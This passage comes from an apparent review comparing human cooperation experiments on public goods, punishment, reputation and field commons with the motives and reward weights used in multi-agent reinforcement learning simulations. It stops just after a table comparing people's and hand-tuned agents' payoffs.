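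In Isaac and Walker's experiment with groups of four, raising m from 0.3 to 0.75 increased first-round contributions by about 15 percentage points, according to Struwe and colleagues, but the gap averaged 38 points over all rounds. Much of the effect therefore appeared as people gained experience. A simulation of trained agents may correctly predict how productivity affects experienced groups but still be wrong about people who have to decide once, for example after a flood.

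### Why contributions fall

In a typical public goods experiment, people contribute about half their tokens at first and less in later rounds. Fehr and Schmidt collected results from 1,042 participants in games without punishment and found that 73% contributed nothing in the final round. An observer would therefore think people were much more cooperative after seeing only the first round than after seeing only the last.

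In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr devised the usual method for finding out who contributes and why. Their 44 participants played once in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and m = 0.4. Each person first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each whole-number average the other three might give, from 0 to 20 tokens. A random draw picked one member of each group to contribute according to their table, while the other three made their ordinary contributions, so any entry in the table could cost the person who wrote it real money.

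A selfish player would write zero in every row, and a player with a fixed w would write the same number in every row. Half the participants were instead conditional cooperators, who wrote larger numbers as the others' average rose. Another 30% were free-riders, who wrote only zeros. About 14% wrote larger numbers until the others' average reached roughly half the tokens, then smaller ones. Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk reviewed 17 replications in *Conditional cooperation: Review and refinement* (2018). Conditional cooperators were again the largest group, at around three in five participants, while around one in five were free-riders, a smaller share than in the original experiment.

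Most conditional cooperators give a little less than the others do, which alone can make contributions decline. Suppose four people each contribute 80% of what the others gave in the previous round. If they start at 12 tokens each, they will be giving 1.6 by the tenth round, even though none of them is a free-rider. Free-riders speed up the decline. Suppose instead that two people match the average of the other three members and two give nothing. If the matchers start at 12 tokens, each sees the others give an average of 4. The matchers then give 4 tokens, and in the next round 1.3. Contributions in real groups fall more slowly, partly because people don't fully revise their expectations after one bad round.

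On this account, people remain as willing to give when others give, but contributions collapse because they come to expect less of each other. This would also explain why restarting the game can raise contributions. In *Why free ride?* (1988), James Andreoni unexpectedly told groups that had finished a series of rounds that they would play again, and contributions rose. If people had stopped contributing simply because they had learned that it loses money, they would have had little reason to resume.

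Cooperation can decline for other reasons outside the laboratory. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, 2026) followed borrowers in Sierra Leone for five years. Members of a group shared responsibility for one loan, and all of them lost access to future credit if the group failed to repay in full. Sabin and colleagues trace much of the long-term decline to departures from rational behaviour that varied systematically over time, whereas theories of strategic behaviour and learning usually treat a decline as rational, or as progress towards rationality. A model that fits ten rounds in a laboratory could therefore miss the causes of a decline over years.

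Conditional cooperation also complicates the effect of productivity, because a higher return might make people more willing to match others or just make them expect others to give more. To separate these effects, Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) had the same people fill in contribution tables for several games with different returns. Each table already specifies what the others do, so if people's tables change between games, they are reacting to the return itself.

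Wolff (2025) used measured tables to calculate the stable outcomes, in which everyone's contribution fits everyone else's. These outcomes predicted average behaviour in new one-shot games fairly well, and better when participants could see their partners' tables, which supports the idea that people try to respond to what their partners will do. A promising way to build simulated people may therefore be to measure such tables first and put them into the simulation, instead of searching for a reward that makes a group cooperate.

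### People's weights and agents' weights

Economists estimate the two inequity-aversion weights, α for being behind and β for being ahead, from simple choices about money.

For α they use the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects. After a rejection both get nothing. If the responder receives a share s below one half, accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s), and rejecting is worth zero. A person who is indifferent at s therefore has

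α = s / (1 − 2s)

Someone who accepts a third of the money but rejects anything less has an α of 1. Fehr and Schmidt used results from such games to propose a rough distribution for the population. They assigned 30% of people an α of 0, 30% an α of 0.5, 30% an α of 1 and 10% an α of 4. They inferred β from the proposers' offers, and assigned 30% of people a β of 0, 30% a β of 0.25 and 40% a β of 0.6. The averages are 0.85 for α and about 0.32 for β.

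With these numbers, only people with a β of at least 0.6, or 40% of the population, would ever contribute to a public goods game with m = 0.4. The chance that four random people all qualify is 0.4⁴, or under 3%, and one free-rider is enough to stop the others. The model therefore predicts almost no cooperation in most groups. This is close to what happens in final rounds, but far from the 40% to 50% that people contribute in single decisions. At m = 0.8, the share of potential contributors rises to 70%, so the model predicts a response to productivity that Struwe and colleagues did not find.

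Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann checked whether the weights hold for individuals in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (2011). They estimated each person's α from an ultimatum game. To estimate β, they had people choose between keeping £20 while another person got nothing and both getting £x. A person indifferent between the two has β = 1 − x/20, which is 0.5 if x is 10. The distribution of α was close to Fehr and Schmidt's, but more people had a high β, with 56% at 0.5 or above.

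The same people then played a public goods game and a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moved first. The model predicted overall behaviour quite well, but it was much worse at predicting which individuals would cooperate. A model can thus match a group's average while making large errors about its members, even when the researcher has measured each member's weights directly. These errors may be acceptable for a designer forecasting a group's total, but they are a bigger problem for an agent deciding whether to trust a particular person.

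The weights in simulations look very different from these estimates.

| Whose weights | Behind (α) | Ahead (β) | What the weights multiply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, in Fehr and Schmidt's calibration | 0 to 4, average 0.85 | 0 to 0.6, average 0.32 | gaps in final money payoffs, once |
| Agents of Hughes and colleagues, 2018 | 5 | 0.05 | gaps in running totals of reward, at every step |
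| Agents of Mohamed and colleagues in Clean Up, with true rewards | 0 | 0.03 | gaps in running totals of reward, at every step |
| Agents of Hughes and colleagues, 2025 | 2.4 to 3.0 | 0.16 to 0.20 | gap between own cleaning and the group's average, at every step |

The 2018 agents' penalties for inequality recur at every step, which multiplies them by about 40 if totals fade as fast as in the work of Wang and colleagues. The penalty for being ahead is much smaller than people's at a single step, but after this multiplication it is about six times the human average. An α of 5 becomes a loss of 200 points for falling one apple behind, which is implausible for people because it would mean giving up 200 dollars to avoid being one dollar behind.

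The weights also differ in their units. If a designer makes every apple worth 10 points instead of 1, the gaps between players' rewards in the 2018 formula also become ten times as large, so the same α and β produce the same behaviour. The 2025 formula uses the gap in cleaning, which does not change when apples become more valuable, so the designer would have to multiply both weights by ten to keep the same balance between eating and cleaning. An α of 2.7 in that formula is therefore measured in points per unit of cleaning, while a person's α has no units because it compares money with money.

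A fairer comparison would ignore the weights and compare choices. Researchers could offer trained agents the same options that Blanco and colleagues offered people, with rewards given at the end of an episode, and calculate α and β from the points at which the agents switch. The 2018 dictator-style games were a step in this direction, but they tested only whether agents would give, not how large a loss would make them stop. Agents would need some training on the new options, which could change their behaviour. Even so, α and β measured this way would be much more informative than the weights in the reward formula.

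### How much is confusion?

All these estimates assume that people understand the game. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West dispute this in *Prosocial preferences do not explain human cooperation in public-goods games* (2013). In one condition, participants could put money into a "black box" that returned some amount, without knowing that the amount came from a public goods game with other people. They contributed about as much as participants who knew that their contributions helped others. When the experimenters gave people more information about how contributing benefited the others, contributions fell.

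With Claire El Mouden, they then applied the contribution-table method to games with computers in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods games* (2016). The participants knew that their groupmates were programs, so no other person could gain or lose. About half still filled in the table like conditional cooperators, and about a fifth like free-riders, which is close to the usual result with people. Many conditional cooperators also misunderstood the game, thinking that the most profitable contribution depended on what the others gave, when it was always zero.

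Burton-Chellew and West's alternative is payoff-based learning, in which people try an amount, see what they earn and adjust. Contributions fall because contributing loses money. This theory also predicts that productivity affects contributions even if people have no concern for others. Each token contributed costs 0.7 when m is 0.3 but only 0.25 when m is 0.75. The smaller loss is harder to notice among the changes in earnings that other players cause, so a selfish learner will take longer to stop contributing. Isaac and Walker's table is therefore weaker evidence of altruism than it first appears.

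If this account is right, people in these experiments resemble simulated agents early in training. A model with no social reward could then fit their behaviour, and the decline in contributions would not be evidence that people started out generous and gave less because others disappointed them.

The most direct way to test for concern for others is to change what others gain without changing the cost to the giver. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) point out that raising m changes both. They separated the "internal return" that a contributor gets from the "external return" that each other member gets, and people contributed more when the external return rose. A purely selfish player would ignore the external return, and someone who didn't understand the game would be unlikely to respond in the right direction. This is among the best evidence that part of the giving is deliberate, though it does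 not show how large that part is.

Earlier experiments with computers suggest that both sides are partly right. In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002), Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban had people play with programmed groupmates and attributed about half of all contributions in the ordinary game to confusion. That would still leave a good deal of deliberate cooperation. Such estimates assume that any contribution to a computer is a mistake. But some people may carry over a habit of matching others from daily life, in which case playing with a computer would trigger a social habit rather than show that they have none. Others may think that a table with a row for every possible contribution invites them to vary their answers.

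Colin Camerer replied to the 2013 study by citing evidence of deliberate generosity from other games, other cultures and brain research. Experiments also show that people respond to approval and pay to punish free-riders. However, these findings do not confirm any particular estimate of how generous people are in the public goods game, because people can care about others and still misunderstand the game.

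Comprehension checks don't fully resolve the question either. Struwe and colleagues required participants to answer questions correctly before continuing, including what a contributed token cost the giver and what it returned to each member. The decision screen showed the return again. Participants still contributed 40% to 50% of their tokens, and doubling the return made no clear difference. Ignorance of the cost can't easily explain these contributions, but participants may have known the cost without taking it into account when deciding.

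Researchers who use agents to predict human behaviour should include one condition with computerized partners and another that changes only what others gain. Without these conditions, they might fit a social reward to contributions that people make out of misunderstanding. The fitted reward would then predict too much cooperation once people had enough practice to see what contributing costs them.

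### Two-thirds of the world, at one price

The largest study of human cooperation, *Homo cooperans* (*Science*, 2026), used a much simpler game, played by 101,123 people in 125 countries. About two-thirds cooperated. Their choices depended on their own preferences, what they expected others to do, and what they thought people should do. The importance of each factor varied between countries.

*Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) describes the game and gives results by country for 50,339 people, whom the polling company Gallup interviewed by telephone or in person. The researchers paired each respondent with an anonymous stranger from the same country. Each person could choose $100 or $70, or the equivalent in another currency. If both chose $70, the researchers would donate $400 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. If only one did, that person gave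 up $30 and the charity got nothing.

The $400 costs the two players $60 between them, so each dollar they give up produces about $6.70 for the charity. That is a high productivity compared with the usual public goods game, where a token contributed is worth 1.6 tokens to the group. But the benefit depends on both players. Suppose a person values each donated dollar at v of their own dollars and thinks the other will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is worthwhile if

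v ≥ 30 / (400p) = 0.075 / p

A person needs a v of at least 0.11 to cooperate if they expect 69% of others to do so, and at least 0.27 if they expect only 28% to. Two people who care equally about the climate can therefore make different choices because they expect different levels of cooperation from strangers.

The game also differs from the social dilemmas that agents play. In Clean Up, a free-rider can eat the apples that other players' cleaning produces, but here a player who defects against a cooperator destroys the donation. If both players cooperate, they end up with less money than if both defect, so they gain only to the extent that they value the donation. The game therefore measures whether people will make a joint sacrifice for a distant cause rather than whether they will share work that benefits the whole group.

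In Andre and colleagues' sample, 69% of people cooperated. Country rates ranged from 28% in Egypt to 91% or 92% in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan, and were above 50% in 121 of the 125 countries. A donation needs two cooperators, so outcomes differ even more between countries than cooperation rates do. Two people chosen at random would produce a donation 8% of the time in the least cooperative country and 84% in the most cooperative. Most country samples had only 300 to 500 people, but the variation between countries was four times as large as chance would produce.

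Participants had little money at stake. In 11 countries the choice was hypothetical. In the other 114, the researchers drew one country at random and carried out the choices of 10% of its participants. If each country was equally likely to be drawn, the expected cost of choosing $70 was about 3 cents. An interviewer also heard each answer, so some people may have wanted to appear generous. The 69% may therefore overstate how many people would give up $30 if their choice were private and certain to be carried out. Comparisons between countries are less affected, provided that people everywhere reacted to the stakes and the interviewer in similar ways.

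Confusion is a less convincing explanation here than in the public goods game, because respondents had two options and a short description of what each would do. Andre and colleagues chose this format after tests in six countries showed that some people had trouble with a version that let them choose any amount. That trouble suggests that confusion about standard public goods games could be worse in some populations than among the students who usually play them.

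*Homo cooperans* found that people around the world underestimate how willing others are to cooperate. Correcting this belief with a little information increased cooperation. The formula can explain the increase, because raising someone's estimate from 50% to 69% lowers the v they need to cooperate from 0.15 to 0.11, so people with values in between should switch. This mechanism works on people without changing their motives. Many simulated agents have no explicit belief that an experimenter could correct in this way, and would have to learn from new experience that others had become more cooperative.

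Since everyone faced the same cost and benefit, the study can compare populations at those values but cannot show how they would respond to a change. Two countries with the same cooperation rate at a cost of $30 could differ widely at $40. To test this, the researchers would have had to randomly assign groups different costs or donations. They would also have had to measure expectations at each level, because people who find cooperation expensive will expect fewer others to cooperate.

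Which countries look cooperative also depends on the game. Andre and colleagues compared their national rates with those from a 42-country Prisoner's Dilemma experiment. Countries that cooperated more in one tended to cooperate more in the other, but one set of rates explained only about 9% of the variation in the other. Noise in the national averages accounts for some of this weak fit. Their rates showed no relation to an index that pooled many different experiments. The available choices matter too. In *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, Malthouse and colleagues (2026) added a third option that protects only the person who pays for it, as a sea wall around one's own house would. People may then abandon the public solution without becoming free-riders in the usual sense. A cooperation rate of 69% in a game with two options therefore gives little indication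 of how many people would still cooperate if they could pay to protect only themselves.

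## Human experiments on approval, reputation and peer reward

A programmer can penalize an agent for falling behind its group by adding one term to its reward. Experimenters can't do that to a person, but they can let participants see, judge, fine or pay one another, so that the social rewards and penalties come from other people. If the social rewards in simulations reflect something real in people, participants should contribute more when others can react to what they do, even when the reaction costs them no money.

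### Approval without money

Rege and Telle (2001), in *An Experimental Investigation of Social Norms*, tested whether being seen is enough to make people contribute more to a group. They put 80 students in Oslo, nearly all strangers, into groups of ten. Each student took 150 kroner behind a screen and divided it between an envelope for the group and an envelope to keep. The experimenters doubled the group's money and shared it equally, so a contributor got back a fifth of each krone they gave. In half of the sessions, an experimenter shuffled the sealed group envelopes before opening them, so nobody could tell who had given what. In the other half, each student opened their own group envelope in front of everyone and wrote the amount on a blackboard.

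The students gave 34% of their money on average when they were anonymous and 68% when they had to reveal how much they gave. The averages were 55% and 77% in groups whose instructions called them a "community" and described keeping the money as free-riding. The evidence that being seen increased giving is fairly good, with p-values of 0.011 and 0.044 for the two sets of instructions. The evidence that the wording mattered is weaker.

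The identifiable players in Clean Up may simply have matched the cleaning they saw, but the students in Oslo could not have matched others' contributions, because they sealed their envelopes before any contribution became public. The students may have given more because they expected others to give more in public, but they would have expected this only if they believed that people care about being seen.

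About as many students gave nothing in public as in private. Being seen mainly led students who would have given part of their money to give all of it. With only 20 students in each condition, the evidence is rough, but it suggests that some free-riders don't care what strangers think. The 2025 Clean Up simulation had no such agents, because every agent had a penalty of similar strength.

The effect of being seen also depends on the setting. Rege and Telle report that in an earlier experiment by Gächter and Fehr, revealing names and contributions had a significant effect among people who knew something about each other, but not among strangers. Rege and Telle suspect that strangers in a typical laboratory do not connect an abstract choice on a computer with the norms of everyday life, so they used real cash and envelopes in their own experiment.

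A game played once can't show how long the effect lasts. In *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003) had students in Indiana and Lyon play 30 rounds in three blocks of ten, with the usual four players, 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4. In the middle block, players saw each other's contributions and could then send each other between 0 and 10 points. In some groups, the points only expressed disapproval. In others, each point also cut the recipient's earnings for that round by 10% and cost the sender money.

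Disapproval alone raised average contributions from 6.6 tokens in the first block to 9.0 in the second, while fines raised them from 6.0 to 11.1. The two worked equally well for about five rounds, then fines worked better. In the last block, which had no points of either kind, contributions fell in all 23 groups. People often contribute more when a new block begins, as Andreoni's restarted groups did, so the new block may account for part of the rise in round 11. But round 21 also began a new block, and contributions were lower after it, so the points are the more likely cause.

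Disapproval also worked differently from the penalty in the Clean Up simulation, which grows steadily as soon as an agent falls below the group's average. People who received disapproval points tended to raise their contributions only if they got more than 15 of the possible 30. One player could send at most 10, so at least two people had to disapprove strongly, whereas the simulated penalty doesn't require any such agreement. With fines, a single point was enough on average to raise contributions.

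When Masclet and colleagues put players into new groups every round, people who could express disapproval contributed an average of 5.0 tokens, compared with 9.0 in groups that stayed together. Some of the effect in stable groups may therefore have come from people taking disapproval points as a warning that the sender would soon stop contributing. An agent with a fixed dislike of falling behind would respond to being behind whether or not it expected to meet the same players again.

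Reputation increases cooperation more when it has practical consequences. Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002), in *Reputation helps solve the "tragedy of the commons"*, alternated rounds of a public goods game with rounds in which players could help one another individually. Contributions stayed high while players expected more helping rounds, and quickly dropped to zero once they did not. This fits competitive altruism, the idea behind the Clean Up model, better than it fits the model's formula. The formula penalizes an agent for cleaning too little even if no one will ever reward it for cleaning.

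People may not need to judge each other in order to cooperate. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017), in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, found that a simple message appealing to participants' goodwill could achieve high cooperation over many rounds without punishment. A trained agent would have no reason to respond to such a message unless its designer had linked the words to its reward.

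### Paying to punish

Many simulated agents can fine each other, and experimenters have given people the same option. In a game with a known last round, a selfish person should never pay to fine someone, because a fine in the last round brings no later benefit, and the same reasoning then applies to every earlier round. If nobody will fine anyone, the option to do so should not affect contributions either.

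In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) showed that both predictions are wrong. Their 112 participants played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group of four, and others joined a random new group every round. A player could send up to ten punishment points to each groupmate, and each point removed 10% of the recipient's earnings for the round. One point cost the sender one token, and the price per point rose with the number sent, so ten points cost 30 tokens in total.

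| Average contribution out of 20 tokens | No fines, all rounds | Fines, all rounds | No fines, last round | Fines, last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In stable groups, 82.5% of people contributed everything in the last round with fines, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without fines. Players mostly fined those who gave less than the others. People in stable groups who gave at least 14 tokens less than the average received a mean of 6.8 penalty points, which took away about two thirds of their earnings for that round.

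Participants could not build a reputation, because the screen listed the other players' contributions in a new random order each round. They still punished other players, even in groups that changed every round. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger at free-riders, which makes the threat of punishment believable even though punishing costs the punisher money.

The speed of the response matters as much for transfer as its size. When the experimenters introduced fines after ten rounds without them, contributions jumped in the next round, before anyone could have been fined. In the six stable groups that played in this order, people gave more in round 11 than they had in round 1, so a fresh start can't easily explain the jump. These people were reacting to what they expected others to do. A newly trained agent can't react this way, because it has to receive many fines before it learns to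 avoid them.

Other evidence also suggests that incentives affect people mostly through expectations. In *The dynamics of human behavior in the public goods game*, Dong, Zhang and Tao (2016) studied rewards and punishments that came from an institution instead of other players. They found that people on average did not react to these incentives, and that self-interest and the behaviour of others were enough to explain how choices changed over time. If this is right, a model in which people adjust to the rewards and fines they have personally received could predict the level of cooperation correctly but be wrong about its cause.

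### The same rule in sixteen cities

Most early experiments on punishment took place in the United States and Western Europe. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, with the same members throughout each set of ten. The MPCR was again 0.4. Each punishment point cost the sender one token and the recipient three.

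At these prices, punishment is a strong incentive but expensive for the group. Contributing a token costs the contributor a net 0.6, so a selfish player should be willing to contribute up to five more tokens to avoid one punishment point. But each point destroys four tokens in all, and each extra token contributed adds only 0.6 to the group's total, so the group recovers its loss only if the point leads people to contribute almost seven more tokens, now or later. If the multiplier were 3 instead of 1.6, two more tokens would be enough, so a group has more reason to want its members to punish when cooperation is more productive.

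In 11 of 16 cities, people contributed more when they could fine each other, although the evidence was weak in some of these. In the other five, contributions did not change significantly.

| City | Average contribution without fines | With fines | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
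| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

The difference came mainly from antisocial punishment, Herrmann and colleagues' term for fining someone who gave as much as the punisher or more. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some cities people fined generous players as heavily as free-riders. Punishment of free-riders varied much less between cities. People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). In those cities, fining low contributors also did less to raise their contributions, perhaps because giving more didn't protect them from further fines.

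Revenge partly explains why some people fined cooperators. People who had received fines in one round were more likely to fine cooperators in the next, presumably because they suspected the cooperators of having fined them. Some may also have wanted to come out ahead, since a fine costs the recipient three times as much as the sender, or resented people whose generosity made others look bad.

Inequity aversion does not predict such fines. In this game, someone who contributed more than the punisher has earned less before the fines, so a punisher who dislikes unequal payoffs has no reason to reduce that person's earnings further. A simulation with inequity-averse agents could therefore describe punishment in Boston fairly well but miss the fines on cooperators that matter most in Athens. Agents like those of Vinitsky and colleagues, which learn from public sanctions what their group disapproves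 of, might do better, because they could learn to disapprove of cooperation in a population that often fined cooperators.

Across the 16 cities, average contributions without fines account for only about 18% of the variation in average contributions with them. For example, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston when fines were not allowed, but little more than half as much when they were. A simulation could therefore match every city perfectly in the game without fines and still fail to predict the effect of allowing them.

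Antisocial punishment was more severe in countries where surveys found more tolerance of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. These correlations don't establish a cause, because there was one group of students per city and the countries differed in many other ways. But they suggest that people bring expectations about punishment into the laboratory. Agents that start training with random behaviour have no such expectations, and if they share a training history they may all learn the same convention. Sixteen groups of agents from one simulated population are therefore a poor substitute for students from 16 cities.

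### Rewards between peers

Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, compared fines with rewards in groups that stayed together. According to *Social Environment Shapes the Speed of Cooperation*, 192 students in the Boston area played a public goods game in groups of four for up to 50 rounds. Depending on their group, players could reward each other after each round, punish each other, do both, or do neither.

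Rewards were as effective as punishment at sustaining contributions, and people earned more with rewards. In groups that had both options, rewards increased contributions and earnings, while punishment had no effect on contributions and lowered earnings. The higher earnings with rewards match the mathematical model of Han and colleagues, in which reward produced more welfare than punishment. Punishment often produced more cooperation than reward in that model, unlike in these results, but the model leaves out repeated meetings, which give people a chance to return a favour.

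The size of the rewards makes the comparison of earnings less impressive. A player could pay 4 units to give someone else 12, so two players who rewarded each other both gained 8, whatever they had contributed. If all four members rewarded everyone else, each would pay 12 units and receive 36, for a gain of 24 per round, compared with 12 if everyone contributed fully to the public good. Rewarding was therefore productive in itself, as in the model, and here it could earn players more than the original game.

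*Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* describes two experiments with weaker results, in which people learned that they had received a reward but not who had sent it. In one, by Sefton and colleagues, rewards increased cooperation only temporarily. In the other, by Vyrastekova and van Soest, rewards increased cooperation if they were worth more to the recipient than to the giver, but simple transfers of money were ineffective. Under these conditions, people had little to gain from a reputation for rewarding cooperation.

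This is a reason for caution about methods in which agents learn to pay each other, such as that of Yang and colleagues. Their agents estimate how a payment will change what the recipient learns, so they have a selfish reason to pay even anonymously. A person trying to influence strangers this way would need to make the same kind of estimate, and would bear the whole cost of the payment while sharing the benefits with the rest of the group.

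Giving people a way to reward each other can sometimes change their behavior even when they rarely use it. *Exploiting a cognitive bias promotes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* added a reward option to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The median cooperation rate rose from 31% to 61%, although players chose the option less than 4% of the time. The proposed explanation is the decoy effect, in which an inferior option makes a similar but better one look more attractive. Ordinary cooperation may have looked better next to a costlier way to cooperate. A learner that had correctly learned each action's value would ignore the inferior option.

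### A commons in real time

In the experiments described so far, people cooperate by choosing a number of tokens. The experiment in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (2010), by Marco Janssen, Robert Holahan, Allen Lee and Elinor Ostrom, was closer to Clean Up and Harvest. Groups of five moved around a shared grid on their screens and collected tokens worth real money in four-minute rounds. An empty square was more likely to refill when more of the squares around it held tokens, much as in Harvest.

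Groups that could neither talk nor punish tended to strip the grid quickly. The experimenters let some groups exchange text messages, some pay to fine each other, and some do both. Messages increased the total harvest with or without fines, but fines alone did not, even though people used them. In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, by contrast, anonymous fines alone more than doubled contributions.

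A likely reason is that players in a public goods game always know what a fine is for. Everyone can see that contributing 20 tokens is best for the group and that 2 is low. In a shared orchard, a player who gets fined may not know whether they harvested too early, too fast or in the wrong place. In a chat, the group can agree to wait until the tokens have spread, or give each person a corner of the grid. Hertz and colleagues point to a similar pattern in long-lasting fisheries, where the rules mainly limit where, when and how people fish rather than how much they catch.

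The result also contrasts with the 2018 Harvest simulations, in which one inequity-averse agent in five could improve the group's harvest by fining the others. Those agents could not talk, but they had a very long time to learn which actions led to fines, whereas people had only a few rounds. This suggests that a group can eventually learn from fines how to manage a commons, but that people with little time need another way to find out what the fines mean. Researchers who want to predict human behaviour in Harvest would do well to include communication, which most of the simulations described so far leave out.

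### Outside the laboratory

The effect of being seen has held up in at least one large field experiment. Erez Yoeli, Moshe Hoffman, David Rand and Martin Nowak worked with a Californian electricity company for *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment* (2013). The company wanted residents to accept a device that could limit their air conditioning when high demand threatened to cause a blackout. Everyone benefits from avoiding a blackout, but only the households that accept the device bear the discomfort.

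The researchers posted sign-up sheets in shared areas of housing developments with 2,413 residents. On some sheets people wrote their name and unit number, and on others only a code. Three times as many people signed up when their neighbours could identify them. This effect was more than four times that of the company's earlier $25 offer. It was stronger in apartment buildings, where neighbours are more likely to meet, than in separate houses. Both kinds of sheet showed how many people had signed up, so the difference is better evidence for reputation than the comparison in Clean Up. The experiment does not show how residents would behave if they had to renew their decision every week, or if they gradually got used to being visible.

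Other field studies test whether people who cooperate in experiments also cooperate in daily life. In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (2010), Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld studied 49 groups that manage forests in Ethiopia. They used an experimental game to identify conditional cooperators and assessed the state of each group's forest. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had healthier forests, and conditional cooperators spent more time patrolling to keep others from taking too much wood.

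Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt found a similar link among people who fish at a Brazilian lake, in *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience in the Tragedy of the Commons* (2011). Fine-mesh nets and shrimp traps with small holes catch young animals before they can grow and breed. People who contributed more in a public goods game used equipment that let more of the young escape, as did people who were more patient in a separate experiment about money now or later. Patience is easy to overlook when comparing people with agents, because the designer fixes it in the agents' discount rate.

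Both studies are correlational, so the influence may run the other way. People living in a village with a well-managed forest could learn to expect cooperation and to return it. Either way, behavior in the games was related to how people treated a real commons.

Steven Levitt and John List are more sceptical in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (2007). They argue that people in a laboratory can look more generous than they are elsewhere because they know researchers are watching, face an unusual moral choice with modest stakes, and have chosen to take part. They cite List's experiments with sports card dealers, who gave better cards to buyers who offered more. The dealers did this much less in their ordinary trade, when they did not know anyone was studying them, except for local dealers with a reputation to protect.

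The objection about being watched is partly a claim that social rewards work. People who give more when a neighbour can see them probably also give more when a researcher can. This makes it hard to find a human equivalent of an agent with no social reward. Even "anonymous" participants usually know that someone will analyse their choices, so comparing anonymous and identifiable conditions may understate how much people's behaviour depends on the judgement of others. Researchers may also overestimate how much people cooperate when nobody is watching.

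In the most direct test of whether games predict how individuals behave elsewhere, Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez had people play several standard games and then face requests for help outside them, such as carrying boxes, lending a phone or giving to charity. *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (2019) reports that the games poorly explained both this behaviour and what people said they had done in the past. It also reviews earlier studies, in which only around 40% of the reported correlations between games and field behaviour were statistically significant.

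Noise could explain part of the weakness. Whether someone lends a phone on a particular day depends on their mood, their battery and who is asking, and one choice in a game is also an imprecise measure of generosity. Suppose that people's general generosity in games correlates at 0.5 with their general generosity in life, but that only 40% of the variation in each single measurement reflects it. The expected correlation between one choice in a game and one act of help would then be 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. The studies in Ethiopia and Brazil had less of this noise because forests and fishing equipment reflect many decisions over a long time. Their games also resembled the real problem more closely than a public goods game resembles lending a phone.

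Noise is only a partial answer to the objection, because it also limits how well anyone can predict one person's next decision. For a simulation, the gap between people's behaviour in the game and outside it adds to the gap between agents and laboratory participants. If agents' choices correlated at 0.5 with those of the people they modelled, and those people's choices in the game correlated at 0.2 with what they did outside it, the agents would predict individual behaviour outside the laboratory very poorly unless they had other information about it.

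The effect of a rule may carry over better than a person's score does. Making contributions visible doubled giving among students in Oslo and tripled sign-ups among residents in California, although neither study tried to predict what individuals would do. But the 16-city experiment is a reason to be cautious even about rules. Researchers would need to test whether publishing contributions works in each new place, and check whether people there use the information to shame free-riders or to single out the generous.

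## Learning models and language-model agents compared with human data

Researchers can check a simulation against people without recruiting anyone, because decades of experiments have left records of how people played. But few studies of cooperation have fixed a model and then predicted data the researchers did not use to build it.

### Motives chosen by hand

Bühren, Haarde and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences in the public goods game*, tried to reproduce an earlier punishment experiment by Bühren and Astrid Dannenberg. In that experiment, people first made a one-off contribution, and the experimenters then sorted them into groups of five low, middle or high contributors. Each group played 24 rounds with 100 tokens per person and an MPCR of 0.3. Every four rounds, the members voted on whether to fine anyone who contributed less than everything. The fine was either mild (50 tokens)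 or severe (90 tokens), and having the rule cost each member a fee of 5 or 20 tokens per round. Before any fine, a player who kept all 100 tokens earned 70 more than one who contributed them all, so a selfish player would contribute only under the severe fine.

The simulated agents' reward was a weighted sum of five motives: their own payoff, equal contributions, doing better than the others, the group's average contribution, and their own contribution. Bühren and colleagues chose the weights by hand so that each extra token raised the reward of "high" agents slightly and lowered that of "low" agents. The agents then learned by trial and error for 300 rounds.

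| Group and rule | People's average payoff | Agents' average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low contributors, no fine | 108 | 100 |
| Low contributors, mild fine | 101 | 45 |
| Low contributors, severe fine | 106 | 130 |
| Middle contributors, no fine | 114 | 128 |
| High contributors, no fine | 141 | 147 |
| High contributors, severe fine | 122 | 130 |

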